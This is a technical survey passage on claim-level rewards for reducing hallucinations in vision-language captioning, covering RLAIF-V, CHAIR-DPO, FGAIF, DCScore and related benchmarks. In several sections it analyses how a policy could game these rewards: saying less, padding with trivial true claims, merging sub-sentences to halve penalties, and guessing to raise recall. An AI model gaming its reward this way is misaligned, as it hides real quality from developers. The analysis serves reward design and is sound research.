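*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. People labelled about 104,000 sentences from captions written by a range of models, leaving out sentences whose correctness they couldn't determine. Each verifier then received an image with one sentence and scored how well they matched, from 0 to 100.

The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The table shows six of the verifiers. Its first column averages the results for four older captioning models: ShareGPT4V, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2 and CogVLM.

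| Verifier | Older models' captions | Llama-4's | GPT-4o's | GPT-5's | Gemini 3 Pro's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.2 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 52.9 |
| Llama-4 (smaller version) | 78.8 | 59.9 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.9 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 62.9 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.3 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 |

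The best verifiers are good at finding errors in older models' captions but much worse at finding them in recent models' captions. Gemini 3 Pro performs close to chance when checking its own captions. Self-agreement doesn't fully explain this, because every verifier in the study did poorly on those captions, and the best scored 62.2.

Llama-4 gives clearer evidence of shared errors. It beats Qwen2.5 32B on the captions of all seven other models and loses only on its own. GPT-4o shows a similar pattern, trailing Gemini 2.0 Flash by at most about two points on the older models' and Llama-4's captions, but by seven on both its own and GPT-5's. A newer or older model from the same developer may therefore not be independent enough to serve as a verifier.

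Strong policies also make few errors, so verifiers face the same base-rate problem as object detectors. The annotators found a hallucination in only 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences. Gemini 3 Pro had an AUROC of 75.8 on these captions. If its scores for correct and incorrect sentences followed normal curves of equal width, and the threshold balanced the two error rates, it would misjudge about 31% of each group. Only 13% of the sentences it rejected would then contain a hallucination. A stricter threshold for rejection would make rejections more reliable but miss more errors.

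Single claims should be easier to verify than these sentences, which average almost 18 words. Models released since the test may do better. Saito and colleagues also found that verifiers tended to accept sentences from the beginning of a caption whether or not they were correct.

If a reward treats objects, attributes and relations separately, a verifier's accuracy on each type of claim matters more than its average accuracy. HalDec-Bench labels errors by type, and attribute errors are the most common for many captioning models. But its main results compare verifiers by the source of the caption, so they don't show whether a verifier that reliably finds missing objects also checks relations well.

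Measuring that requires questions with clear answers, which are hard to write for relations. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) generated 600 questions, 150 in each of four categories, about CLEVR, a set of computer-made scenes with a complete record of the objects and their positions. A later check found that 94 of the relation questions either didn't identify exactly one object or had more than one correct answer. It also flagged 23 attribute questions and 21 existence questions, but no counting questions. If automatically generated relation questions are often unclear even for simple, fully recorded scenes, some of a verifier's apparent errors on relations in real photos will be caused by faulty questions.

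## Turning claim verdicts into a training reward

Once every claim has a verdict, a training method must combine the verdicts into a signal it can optimize. RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO turn them into preference pairs for DPO, while FGAIF turns them into penalties for PPO. Even if every verdict is correct, the combining rule affects what the policy learns, because it determines how much one more true claim counts for an answer relative to how much one more false claim counts against it.

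### RLAIF-V's rejection count

Yu and colleagues give each answer the score

S = −n_rej

where n_rej is the number of claims the verifier rejects. Accepted claims don't affect the score. One round of training works like this:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each of 4,000 prompts under the same settings.
2. The verifier checks the claims, and each answer gets its score.
3. A program pairs up answers to the same prompt whenever one scores higher than the other. Answers with equal scores form no pair.
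4. The program keeps at most two random pairs per prompt, which Yu and colleagues found costs little performance.
5. It balances the average lengths by dropping pairs whose better answer is too short.
6. DPO trains the policy on the remaining pairs for four epochs, with β = 0.1.

Yu and colleagues run four rounds, so the policy trains on at most 32,000 pairs. Each round needs new answers because the policy's mistakes change as it learns.

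Checking the claims takes most of the time. For the 7B model, collecting the data took 48 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, and training took six hours.

The policy's own answers also seem to make better training data than other models' answers. Yu and colleagues compared their method with RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected hallucinations by hand. On Object HalBench, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated an object in 28.5% of its responses after training on RLHF-V's human feedback, and in 10.1% after training on pairs of its own answers to the same prompts.

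Their explanation is that none of the answers in RLHF-V came from LLaVA-1.5 7B. About two thirds came from Muffin and the original LLaVA, whose scores across eight question types correlate slightly negatively with LLaVA-1.5's. Eight data points are weak evidence, but another experiment fits the explanation. Pairs built from OmniLMM 12B's answers did reduce hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5, and the two models' scores correlate at 0.81. Answers from a model other than the policy may therefore work, as long as the two have similar weaknesses.

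### CHAIR-DPO's lower share

CHAIR-DPO compares its two answers by CHAIR_i, which is a share instead of a count, and the answer with the lower value becomes the preferred one. If the two values are equal, Compagnoni and colleagues discard the pair.

This removes nearly 90% of the data and leaves about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Many ties probably come from short answers that mention no COCO object, or from pairs where neither answer has an error. RLAIF-V should lose fewer prompts to ties because it can choose among more than two answers.

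Keeping the ties would mean choosing the better answer at random. Compagnoni and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without them. With β = 0.3, discarding ties reduced the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination from 20.2% to 16.2%, and the results for two other values of β were similar. On COCO photos the benefit was smaller, and with β = 0.2 the rate rose slightly, from 14.0% to 14.4%. Random labels mostly add noise, so a moderate benefit from removing them is plausible. Discarding ties also makes training much faster, since only a tenth of the data remains.

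But some ties contain useful information. Suppose one answer names only the woman in the example photo, while the other also names the table, the laptop and the cups. Both have a CHAIR_i of zero, so CHAIR-DPO discards the pair, although the policy could have learned from it that the fuller answer is better. RLAIF-V would discard it too, since neither answer has a rejected claim.

Both methods also discard how much better the winning answer is. DPO uses only which answer ranked higher, so it makes no distinction between a losing answer with one hallucinated object and one with eight when each is paired with a perfect answer.

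CHAIR-DPO does not balance the lengths of the answers. It also uses CHAIR_i to choose the final model, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest value on 500 held-out examples. This selection tends to favour a checkpoint that has learned to name fewer, safer objects.

### Count against share

The example answer has ten claims, of which three are false. Compare it with a shorter answer to the same prompt:

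> There is a woman in a red sweater and a dog.

This has four claims (the woman, the sweater, its colour and the dog), and two are false. The table also includes an empty answer and a padded version of the long answer, with five trivial additions such as "There is a wall" and "The table has a top".

| Answer | Claims | Rejected | Score by count | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 3 | −3 | 30% |
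| Short | 4 | 2 | −2 | 50% |
| Long with padding | 15 | 3 | −3 | 20% |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The short answer has fewer rejected claims, but the long one has a smaller share of its claims rejected. Both make the same two mistakes, a red sweater and a dog. The long answer has a third rejected claim only because it adds that the dog is asleep under the table. If the program ignored claims that depend on an object that isn't in the image, each answer would have two rejected claims.

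The two rules can disagree only when the answers differ in their number of claims. Suppose one answer has a rejected claims out of m and the other has b out of k, with a larger than b. The first answer loses by count but wins by share if

m / k > a / b

In the example, 10/4 is 2.5 and 3/2 is 1.5, so the rules rank the two answers differently. When the second answer has no rejected claims, it ranks higher under both rules. The rankings should therefore differ most often for a policy that makes some errors in nearly every answer.

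The rules also give the policy different incentives to add claims. If the verifier would reject a new claim with probability p, adding it changes the count score by −p on average, so the policy can't gain by adding claims and loses a little if they are uncertain. The share score improves on average whenever p is lower than the share of claims already rejected. A policy with 30% of its claims rejected would therefore benefit from adding claims that the verifier rejects 20% of the time.

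Yu and colleagues tested both rules in RLAIF-V:

| | Share rejected | Number rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Human agreement with the pairs | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Object HalBench, responses with a hallucinated object | 27.1% | 13.3% |
| Object HalBench, hallucinated object mentions | 13.9% | 7.5% |
| MHumanEval, responses with a hallucination | 53.4% | 41.8% |
| AMBER, accuracy on yes-no questions | 78.1% | 79.9% |

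Counting did better on every measure. The percentages suggest that the human agreement sample had 30 pairs. If so, the two methods differed by only four pairs, so the training results are stronger evidence. On MHumanEval, where people judge 146 responses, the model trained on counts hallucinated in 61 and the model trained on shares in 78.

Some of these benchmarks resemble the counting rule, which could favor it. On Object HalBench, for example, a response with one hallucinated object fails however many true claims surround it. But counting also nearly halved the per-mention rate, which is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated.

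A likely reason is that the share depends more than the count does on how the program splits the text. If the language model splits the sentence about the map into four claims in one answer and one claim in another, the shares differ even though both answers are equally accurate. The counts stay the same as long as the verifier accepts all of those claims.

The comparison doesn't include answer length or coverage, though. A model that mentions fewer and safer objects would improve on both Object HalBench measures, so although counting clearly reduced hallucinations, these results can't show that it improved the descriptions.

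### FGAIF's three reward models

Jing and Du label each sub-sentence separately for objects, attributes and relations. The label is 1 if the verifier rejects at least one fact of that type, 0 if it accepts them all, and 2 if there are none. With a perfect verifier, the example would get roughly these labels:

| Sub-sentence | Object | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman in a red sweater sits at a table with a laptop and two cups. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
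| A dog sleeps under the table. | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A framed map hangs on the wall. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She is probably working late to meet a deadline. | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Jing and Du label answers for 3,500 COCO images and train the three reward models on these labels, because running ChatGPT and LLaVA-1.5 on every new answer during reinforcement learning would be slow. Each reward model takes the image, the prompt and the whole answer, and a small classifier predicts a label at the last token of each sub-sentence. The policy then trains on another 14,000 images without new verdicts from LLaVA-1.5.

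This reduces the compute needed for the reward but adds another source of error. The reward models learn any mistakes LLaVA-1.5 makes consistently, and they can make new ones. They also learn from answers written before the policy's training, so they may become less accurate as training changes the policy's answers.

The reward at token t is

r_t = − Σ_l Σ_i 1(t = T_i) · w_l · r_l^i

Here l runs over the three error types and i over the sub-sentences. T_i is the position of the last token of sub-sentence i, and the indicator 1(t = T_i) equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. w_l is the weight given to error type l, and r_l^i is the output of the reward model for that type. The policy therefore gets a penalty only at the end of each sub-sentence.

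The formula doesn't specify how a label becomes the number r_l^i. The number can't sensibly be the label itself, because a sub-sentence without facts would then get twice the penalty of a hallucination. The predicted probability of label 1 would be a natural choice. With perfect predictions and all weights set to 1, the example's four sub-sentences would get −1, −2, 0 and 0. The dog gets twice the penalty of the red sweater because it causes both an object error and a relation error.

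### How PPO uses the penalties

PPO calculates a separate advantage A_t for each token by comparing the value model's estimate of the reward still to come at that token with the rewards that follow.

To limit the size of the update, PPO uses the ratio ρ_t between the token's new probability and its probability when the policy wrote the answer. It maximizes the average of

min( ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )

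where clip keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a probability has moved that far in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no benefit.

A token's advantage depends only on rewards that come after it, so the penalty for the dog doesn't affect the later sentence about the map. Both penalties can still lower the advantages of the tokens for the laptop and the cups, which come earlier and share a sub-sentence with the red sweater. A good value model reduces this problem, because its estimate should fall sharply when the policy writes "dog" and much less when it writes "laptop".

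Jing and Du tested versions of FGAIF with parts removed. The FaithScore values are percentages, and higher is better:

| Version | CHAIR_i | FaithScore | Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reward models | 3.9% | 91.2 | 36% |
| Without the attribute model | 4.1% | 90.3 | 45% |
| Without the relation model | 4.2% | 90.3 | 44% |
| Without the object model | 4.7% | 89.9 | 56% |
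| One coarse reward model | 4.7% | 89.5 | 60% |
| No reinforcement learning | 4.8% | 89.1 | 67% |

The coarse reward model, which scores whole answers, was barely better than no reinforcement learning on CHAIR_i. On MMHal-Bench, the detailed rewards helped much more. The gap between 60% and 36% is about 23 of the 96 answers. But the experiment replaces three error types with one and also replaces sub-sentence rewards with a single score, so it can't show which change matters more.

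FGAIF's rule also gives a sub-sentence with three wrong colours the same attribute label as one with a single wrong colour. If the policy joined two faulty sub-sentences by replacing a comma with "and", it could halve the penalty without correcting anything. Whether a policy would learn to do this depends on how closely the reward models reproduce the labels, but limiting the length of a sub-sentence would be an easy precaution.

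### Saying less and saying the obvious

If the reward only counts hallucinated claims, an empty answer gets a perfect score. FGAIF has the same weakness because its reward penalizes errors but gives no bonus for correct statements. CHAIR_i, which measures the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, is undefined for an empty answer, but an answer can still get a perfect score by mentioning one object that is clearly in the image.

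FaithScore measures precision, the share of claims that are correct, so it doesn't penalize a model for stating fewer facts. Jing and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest reporting the average answer length alongside the score.

In FGAIF's results, InstructBLIP 7B beat FGAIF on both CHAIR and FaithScore with answers about a quarter shorter. Jing and Du attribute its good scores to this brevity, because neither metric measures recall, the share of relevant content that the answer includes. Claims also tend to become less reliable as an answer names more objects, so stopping early can improve even the share of correct claims.

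RLAIF-V's length balancing removes much of the incentive to stop early. If better and worse answers have the same average length, DPO can't separate them by length alone. But only the averages match, so better answers could still be much shorter for some kinds of prompt and longer for others.

Word count is also a poor measure of content. Suppose the policy replaces "A framed map hangs on the wall" with "The room has a calm, cosy feel". Both sentences have seven words, but RLAIF-V's splitter should leave out the second one as an opinion. The answer is then no shorter, but it has lost a claim that the verifier might reject. Counting the accepted claims in each answer would reveal this change.

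The opposite problem is padding, which can inflate rewards based on the share of claims that are true, as in the table above. It can be hard to detect because each added claim is true. CHAIR-DPO is open to a simple form of padding because it counts repeated mentions of the same object separately.

A bonus for accepted claims would make silence less attractive. Suppose each accepted claim earns λ and each rejected claim costs 1. A claim that the verifier rejects with probability p then raises the expected reward if

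p < λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.25, adding a claim increases the policy's expected reward if the claim has less than a 20% chance of rejection. A developer can therefore choose how cautious the policy should be by adjusting λ. But obvious statements such as "There is a wall" also earn 0.25 each, so the bonus rewards padding.

### Recall against a fixed list

A fixed list of objects limits padding because an answer can get credit for each object only once. Nguyen and colleagues use such a list in a score called OCS, which combines precision with recall. The list can come from a detector or from the dataset's annotations.

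The example answer has a precision and recall of 0.8, while "There is a woman" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2. A reward of 1 − CHAIR_i prefers this short answer, 1 to 0.8. F1, a common way to combine precision P and recall R, reverses the order:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The original answer gets 0.8 and the short one 0.33.

Rewarding recall can also encourage guessing. Adding an object that has probability q of being on the list raises expected F1 whenever q is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.8, this means any guess with more than a 40% chance of being right. A policy that detects a table could therefore raise its expected F1 by also mentioning a chair it hasn't detected.

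Giving precision more weight raises this threshold. With F_0.5, which the THRONE benchmark uses, a guess's probability of being correct must exceed the current score divided by 1.25, or 64% at a score of 0.8. A developer who wants fewer hallucinations should therefore be careful with an evenly balanced reward, even though it keeps the model from staying silent.

### DCScore and FeedQuill

Object lists can't measure whether an answer includes colours, actions or positions. *Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends recall to claims of all kinds. Its metric, DCScore, compares a caption with a detailed human description of the image. Human experts split the description into small claims, and a language model does the same for the caption. GPT-4o then checks each of the caption's claims against the image.

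Write P for the caption's claims, P_true for the correct ones, O for the claims in the human description and Q for those the two texts share. Precision and recall are

s_p = |P_true| / |P|

s_r = ( |Q| + |P_true \ Q| ) / ( |O| + |P_true \ Q| )

P_true \ Q is the set of correct claims that the human description doesn't contain. Counting them in both the numerator and the denominator gives a model credit for details the human writer left out, such as the framed map. DCScore calculates F1 once for all claims and once for descriptive claims only, then averages the two.

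To test DCScore, Ye and colleagues had annotators rate 500 captions. DCScore had a correlation of 0.66 with the ratings, compared with 0.35 for RLAIF-V's scoring method and 0.19 for FaithScore. FaithScore did much better in its own study, where people judged only hallucinations. The contrast suggests that people who rate a detailed caption also care about what it leaves out. But Ye and colleagues give the number of annotators only as "X", so it is hard to tell how reliable their ratings are.

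The correlation also depends on the quality of the reference. It fell to 0.55 with short COCO-style captions but was 0.65 with descriptions written by GPT-4o. Detailed descriptions from a model may therefore be good enough for measuring recall, which would make this kind of score more practical for training.

As a reward, though, DCScore would pay for padding. Suppose the human description of the example photo has 12 claims, and five of the answer's seven true claims match it. Adding five trivial true claims that aren't in the description changes the scores like this:

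| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| With padding | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The padded answer covers no more of the human description and still contains both errors. If recall counted only claims from the description, recall would stay at 5/12 and F1 would rise only from 0.52 to 0.55.

For training, Ye and colleagues developed a separate method called FeedQuill. A model writes several answers, a program splits them into claims, and open vision-language models verify each claim. FeedQuill then uses two signals to compare the answers: the share of claims that are correct, and the number of claims, which is included so that very short answers aren't automatically preferred. The resulting preferences are used to train a reward model for PPO.

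The number of claims is easy to measure and doesn't require a human-written description. Rewarding it discourages the trained model from saying too little, but trivial true claims raise both the count and the share of claims judged true. FeedQuill could reduce this problem by counting only claims that are relevant to the user's question or add new information, though a model would then have to judge relevance as well as truth.

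### Credit during online training

Online reinforcement learning scores new answers throughout training. Long and colleagues argue that this is more promising than training on stored preferences because it targets the policy's current mistakes. Online training also makes a good reward more important, because developers can't filter out short preferred answers in advance as they can with a fixed set of pairs.

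GRPO shows why. *VisPlay* (2025), a paper on training vision-language models, gives its formula for the advantage of an answer with reward r_i:

A_i = ( r_i − mean ) / ( standard deviation + ε )

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If all the answers have the same reward, every advantage is zero, so those answers don't affect the update.

Suppose four answers have 3, 2, 1 and 0 rejected claims, and the last one says only "A woman is in a room." If the reward is minus the number of rejected claims, their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, so the update favours the shortest answer most strongly.

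Long and colleagues change both the evidence and how the policy receives credit. They note that sparse annotations leave many correct object claims without a reward. Their dataset, DOPA, labels every concept in a large vocabulary as present or absent in each image. If the vocabulary included maps, the policy could earn credit for mentioning the framed map, and it would receive a penalty for mentioning a dog marked as absent.

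Their training method, SCAPO, then gives each sub-sentence its own credit based on the objects it names, so it can penalize the sub-sentence about the dog and reward the one about the map. FGAIF has a similar aim, but its penalties come from trained reward models and it doesn't reward correct claims.

Other recent methods also reward parts of a caption. *VCap* (2026), which proposes a fact-level reward, lists several that locate errors in the text, balance precision against recall, or score captions with a rubric.

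SCAPO still bases credit only on objects. In the example's first sentence, the woman, the table, the laptop and the cups are all in the photo. A reward for naming them would go to the whole sub-sentence, so it would also make the word "red" more likely.

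## What training on these rewards changed

RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and FGAIF all reduced hallucinations, most clearly of objects, on the benchmarks their developers chose. The improvement was smaller when people judged whole answers. Models trained with CHAIR-DPO also mentioned fewer of the objects that were actually in the image.

### RLAIF-V: objects and everything else

Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with verdicts from LLaVA-NeXT 34B, and OmniLMM 12B with its own verdicts. The table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucination. Object HalBench counts only hallucinated COCO objects. GPT-4 checks for hallucinations of any kind on MMHal-Bench, and people do the same on MHumanEval.

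| Model | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench | MHumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 54.5% | 63.5% | 67.1% |
| after RLAIF-V | 10.5% | 32.3% | 44.5% |
| best of 32 samples | 6.8% | 28.1% | 39.7% |
| OmniLMM 12B | 19.4% | 36.5% | 52.7% |
| after RLAIF-V | 4.5% | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| best of 16 samples | 4.5% | 26.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 28.1% | 45.9% |

LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate fell by 80.7% on Object HalBench but by only 33.7% on MHumanEval. The drops for OmniLMM were similar, at 76.8% and 32.4%.

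Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the tests count. An answer passes MHumanEval only if it has no errors of any kind, so removing the dog from the example answer doesn't help if the answer still calls the sweater red. Omission also works better for objects, because a policy describing a photo can leave out an object it is unsure about, but it can't leave out the sweater's colour when a user asks for it.

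After training, people found hallucinations in 65 of LLaVA-1.5's 146 answers on MHumanEval, which combines 50 detailed descriptions from Object HalBench with the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 31 of the 96 MMHal-Bench answers. If people agreed with GPT-4 about those, the other 34 hallucinated answers were among the 50 descriptions. This rough estimate puts the hallucination rate for descriptions at 68%, although only about a tenth of the answers on Object HalBench contained a hallucinated object.

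This estimate depends on GPT-4's accuracy, but for the descriptions' error rate to be as low as 10%, GPT-4 must have missed hallucinations in 29 of the 65 MMHal-Bench answers it passed. For OmniLMM, the same calculation gives errors in 21 of 50 descriptions (42%), compared with 4.5% on Object HalBench. Most of the hallucinations left in the descriptions therefore seem to be ones that counting COCO objects can't detect.

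Best-of-N selection supports the same conclusion. Choosing among 16 samples left OmniLMM's hallucination rate on Object HalBench at 4.5%, but reduced the number of hallucinated answers on MHumanEval from 52 to 43. Object HalBench was by then too narrow to show the improvement. But the system has to generate 16 or 32 answers for every one it uses.

The trained 7B model also hallucinated less than its verifier, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, which hallucinated in 53.4% of its MHumanEval answers. A policy can evidently learn from a verifier to avoid errors that the verifier makes in its own descriptions. Yu and colleagues emphasise that their models are more trustworthy than GPT-4V. On MHumanEval, the 7B model hallucinated in only two fewer answers than GPT-4V, out of 146. The 12B model's lead of 15 answers is more convincing.

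Both models hallucinated less after training but remained less helpful than GPT-4V. On the larger test split of RefoMB, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with GPT-4V's, first for hallucinations and then overall. Training raised the win rate of OmniLMM, the 12B model, from 45.4% to 54.8% on hallucinations and from 16.5% to 25.9% overall. The overall win rate of LLaVA-1.5, the 7B model, rose only from 15.5% to 18.2%. These gains make it unlikely that the models simply learned to give empty or evasive answers. Training also did not reduce their general ability. On MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 33.3% to 35.4% and OmniLMM from 39.7% to 40.9%.

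### CHAIR-DPO and the loss of coverage

Compagnoni and colleagues report coverage as well as hallucinations. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with different values of β and tested each version on AMBER. A lower β lets the policy move further from the original model.

The last column of the table is an estimate of how many correct objects disappeared for every hallucinated one. With coverage C and a share c of mentioned objects hallucinated, an answer contains about

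C · c / (1 − c)

hallucinated objects per 100 annotated ones. AMBER averages both numbers over responses, so the result is approximate.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER | Responses with a hallucination | Hallucinated share of objects | Coverage | Correct objects lost per hallucination removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.0% | 7.6% | 51.7% | – |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.5 | 18.4% | 3.8% | 48.7% | 1.3 |
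| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.3 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 47.4% | 1.6 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 14.7% | 3.0% | 46.6% | 1.8 |
| REVERSE | 10.2% | 4.0% | 26.9% | 7.9 |

At β = 0.2, the share of responses with a hallucination fell by more than half, and coverage fell by 5.1 points. The answers lost more correct objects than hallucinated ones (5.1 versus about 2.8 per 100 annotated objects) because correct objects were far more common to begin with.

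Training at β = 0.5 lowered the hallucination rate by 16.6 points and coverage by 3 points. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 reduced the hallucination rate by only another 3.7 points, while coverage fell by another 2.1. Someone who needs complete descriptions would therefore do better with β = 0.5, even though its hallucination rate is higher.

REVERSE, a 2025 method, trains a model to recognise likely hallucinations in its own text, which it then rewrites. Its answers were less likely than CHAIR-DPO's to contain a hallucination because they mentioned so few objects, but a larger share of the objects they did mention was hallucinated.

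The comparison is a little unfair to REVERSE because it uses a strict setting of the threshold that controls how readily REVERSE rewrites. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lists results for a looser setting, where coverage was 52.2% but 30.4% of responses still contained a hallucination. CHAIR-DPO's balance between coverage and hallucination lies somewhere between those of the two settings.

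Other training methods have avoided the drop in coverage. Compagnoni and colleagues also list MFPO, a form of preference training with an additional loss that compares images. It reduced the share of hallucinated objects to 4.1%, close to CHAIR-DPO's 3.8% at β = 0.5, while coverage rose to 55.7%. More of MFPO's responses than CHAIR-DPO's contained at least one hallucination (22.5%), which is partly to be expected when answers name more objects. MFPO arguably offers the better balance between coverage and hallucination for detailed descriptions.

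One of CHAIR-DPO's own successful examples shows that training can remove correct details along with false ones. Before training, LLaVA-1.5 described a woman painting a green wall, a couch in the background, two other people and a chair. The two other people and the chair were hallucinations. After training, the description left them out and added the woman's glasses, but it also omitted the couch and the colour of the wall. It shrank from 86 words to 52, and some of those 52 went to remarks such as how she applies the paint "with precision".

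### Side effects on other tasks

Compagnoni and colleagues also tested two trained models on general benchmarks. MME perception consists of basic visual questions, MMMU of college-level problems, and AI2D of questions about diagrams. The table gives the models' scores before and after training with β = 0.2.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-MORE-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MME perception | 1474 → 1519 | 1532 → 1413 |
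| SEED-Bench | 61.6 → 60.7 | 64.1 → 64.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 → 35.2 | 39.4 → 36.8 |
| ScienceQA | 69.0 → 69.3 | 76.3 → 74.2 |
| AI2D | 56.4 → 54.7 | 61.8 → 59.0 |

LLaVA-1.5's scores changed little, but LLaVA-MORE, which uses a newer language model, scored lower on four of the five. Compagnoni and colleagues consider this acceptable given the fall in hallucinations. On AMBER, LLaVA-MORE's hallucination rate fell from 38.4% to 14.2%, while its coverage fell by only 3.5 points. That may justify the lower scores for a captioning tool, but probably not for an assistant that answers questions about diagrams.

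Using β = 0.5 to keep LLaVA-MORE closer to the original model didn't solve the problem. It still scored only 1417 on MME perception and 59.3 on AI2D. The number of updates may be a cause. Compagnoni and colleagues used batches of 16 examples for LLaVA-MORE and 64 for LLaVA-1.5, with the same peak learning rate, so one pass through the data took about 4,800 updates for LLaVA-MORE and 1,100 for LLaVA-1.5. Training LLaVA-MORE with the larger batch would show whether the newer model is really more fragile.

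### How much of FGAIF's gain came from the reward

FGAIF's results look best next to the original LLaVA 7B, but that comparison includes more than the effect of the reward. Jing and Du started from the same base model as LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier project that trained on human feedback. Their ablation includes a version without reinforcement learning, which separates the two effects:

| | LLaVA 7B | FGAIF without reinforcement learning | FGAIF |
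|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_i | 9.1% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| CHAIR_s | 22.0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| POPE, F1 | 66.4 | 81.0 | 83.4 |
| FaithScore | 88.9 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 76% | 67% | 36% |

On CHAIR_s, 15 of the 15.8 points of improvement came before reinforcement learning began. The reward had a much larger effect on MMHal-Bench, where it accounts for 31 of the 40 points. It also accounts for most of the gain in FaithScore, but FaithScore uses the same verifier as FGAIF's training. The MMHal-Bench result is better evidence that the reward worked, because that benchmark uses GPT-4 as its judge.

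FGAIF's answers were also 72% shorter than LLaVA's, which makes the CHAIR results in the first column hard to compare with those in the last. LLaVA-RLHF 7B is a fairer comparison because its answers were about as long as FGAIF's. FGAIF had fewer hallucinated object mentions (3.9% against 4.6%) and a lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench (36% against 68%). It also scored higher on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general helpfulness (100.1 against 94.1). LLaVA-RLHF did slightly better only on POPE's hardest questions, which ask about absent objects that would fit the scene (80.7% accuracy against FGAIF's 79.6%).

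These benchmarks can rank the same model very differently. Among the nine models in Jing and Du's comparison, MiniGPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench (24%) but the worst FaithScore (63.9). A result that appears on only one of them is therefore somewhat suspect.

### When the reward and the benchmark share a vocabulary

CHAIR-DPO's reward covers only COCO's 80 object types, and two of its three benchmarks, the COCO photos and Object HalBench, count the same objects. A policy could score well on those two benchmarks by becoming more cautious about naming these objects while still hallucinating others, such as maps and lamps.

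AMBER is a better test because it has a larger vocabulary and separate images. At β = 0.2, CHAIR-DPO reduced the share of responses with a hallucination by 82% on Object HalBench, 72% on the COCO photos and 58% on AMBER. The smaller reduction on AMBER could mean some of the improvement is limited to COCO's vocabulary.

RLAIF-V's results make that explanation less likely, because its verifier can check any claim and uses no object list. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16.0% of RLAIF-V's responses on AMBER's description task contained a hallucination, compared with 36.4% for the original LLaVA-1.5-7B.

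| Reduction in responses with a hallucination | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-DPO | 82% | 58% |
| RLAIF-V | 81% | 56% |

The two methods show almost the same difference between benchmarks, although only one of them trains on COCO's vocabulary, so AMBER is probably harder to improve on. But both methods trained on some COCO photos, and familiarity with that kind of image could still help them on Object HalBench. Splitting AMBER's results by whether the object is in COCO's vocabulary would be a more direct test and would need no new annotations.

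Coverage, however, differs between the methods. RLAIF-V's was 50.2%, 0.8 points below the original model's. CHAIR-DPO lost 4.3 points of coverage while reaching a similar hallucination rate of 16.2%. A plausible reason for RLAIF-V's smaller loss is that it balances answer lengths, since CHAIR-DPO has no similar step. But RLAIF-V also trains for four rounds and checks more kinds of claims, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

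### Correcting answers without training

Two methods from 2026 intervene while the model generates its answer, without changing its parameters. They are a useful comparison because training on a reward is only worthwhile if it works better than these methods, or as well with less computation at run time.

Yang and colleagues call their method verifier-guided decoding. Its verifier is a small linear classifier that reads the model's attention, not the image.

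1. The model writes its answer as usual until it names an object.
2. The classifier measures how much attention each part of the network pays to the image and to the first token of the input, where unused attention tends to collect. From this pattern and the model's confidence, it estimates the risk that the object isn't in the image.
3. If the risk is above a threshold, the program goes back to just before the object's name, blocks the name and its synonyms, and lets the model continue from there.

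The attention pattern contains information that the model's confidence doesn't. A model can assign a high probability to a word that has little basis in the image. Confidence alone separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.935 for the full classifier.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates most often at the start of each phrase. Their method, phase-wise self-reward decoding, has the model judge phrases from its own answers and trains a small image-text model to reproduce those judgments. This reward model scores each phrase as the model writes a new answer. If the score is too low, the method tries other first words for the phrase, and then a stronger penalty against text that depends too little on the image.

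The table compares both methods with RLAIF-V on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Yang and colleagues set their threshold to keep either 90% or 70% of correct object mentions in separate calibration data. The last column uses the same estimate as before.

| AMBER | Responses with a hallucination | Hallucinated share of objects | Coverage | Correct objects lost per hallucination removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.4% | 7.8% | 51.0% | – |
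| RLAIF-V | 16.0% | 2.9% | 50.2% | 0.3 |
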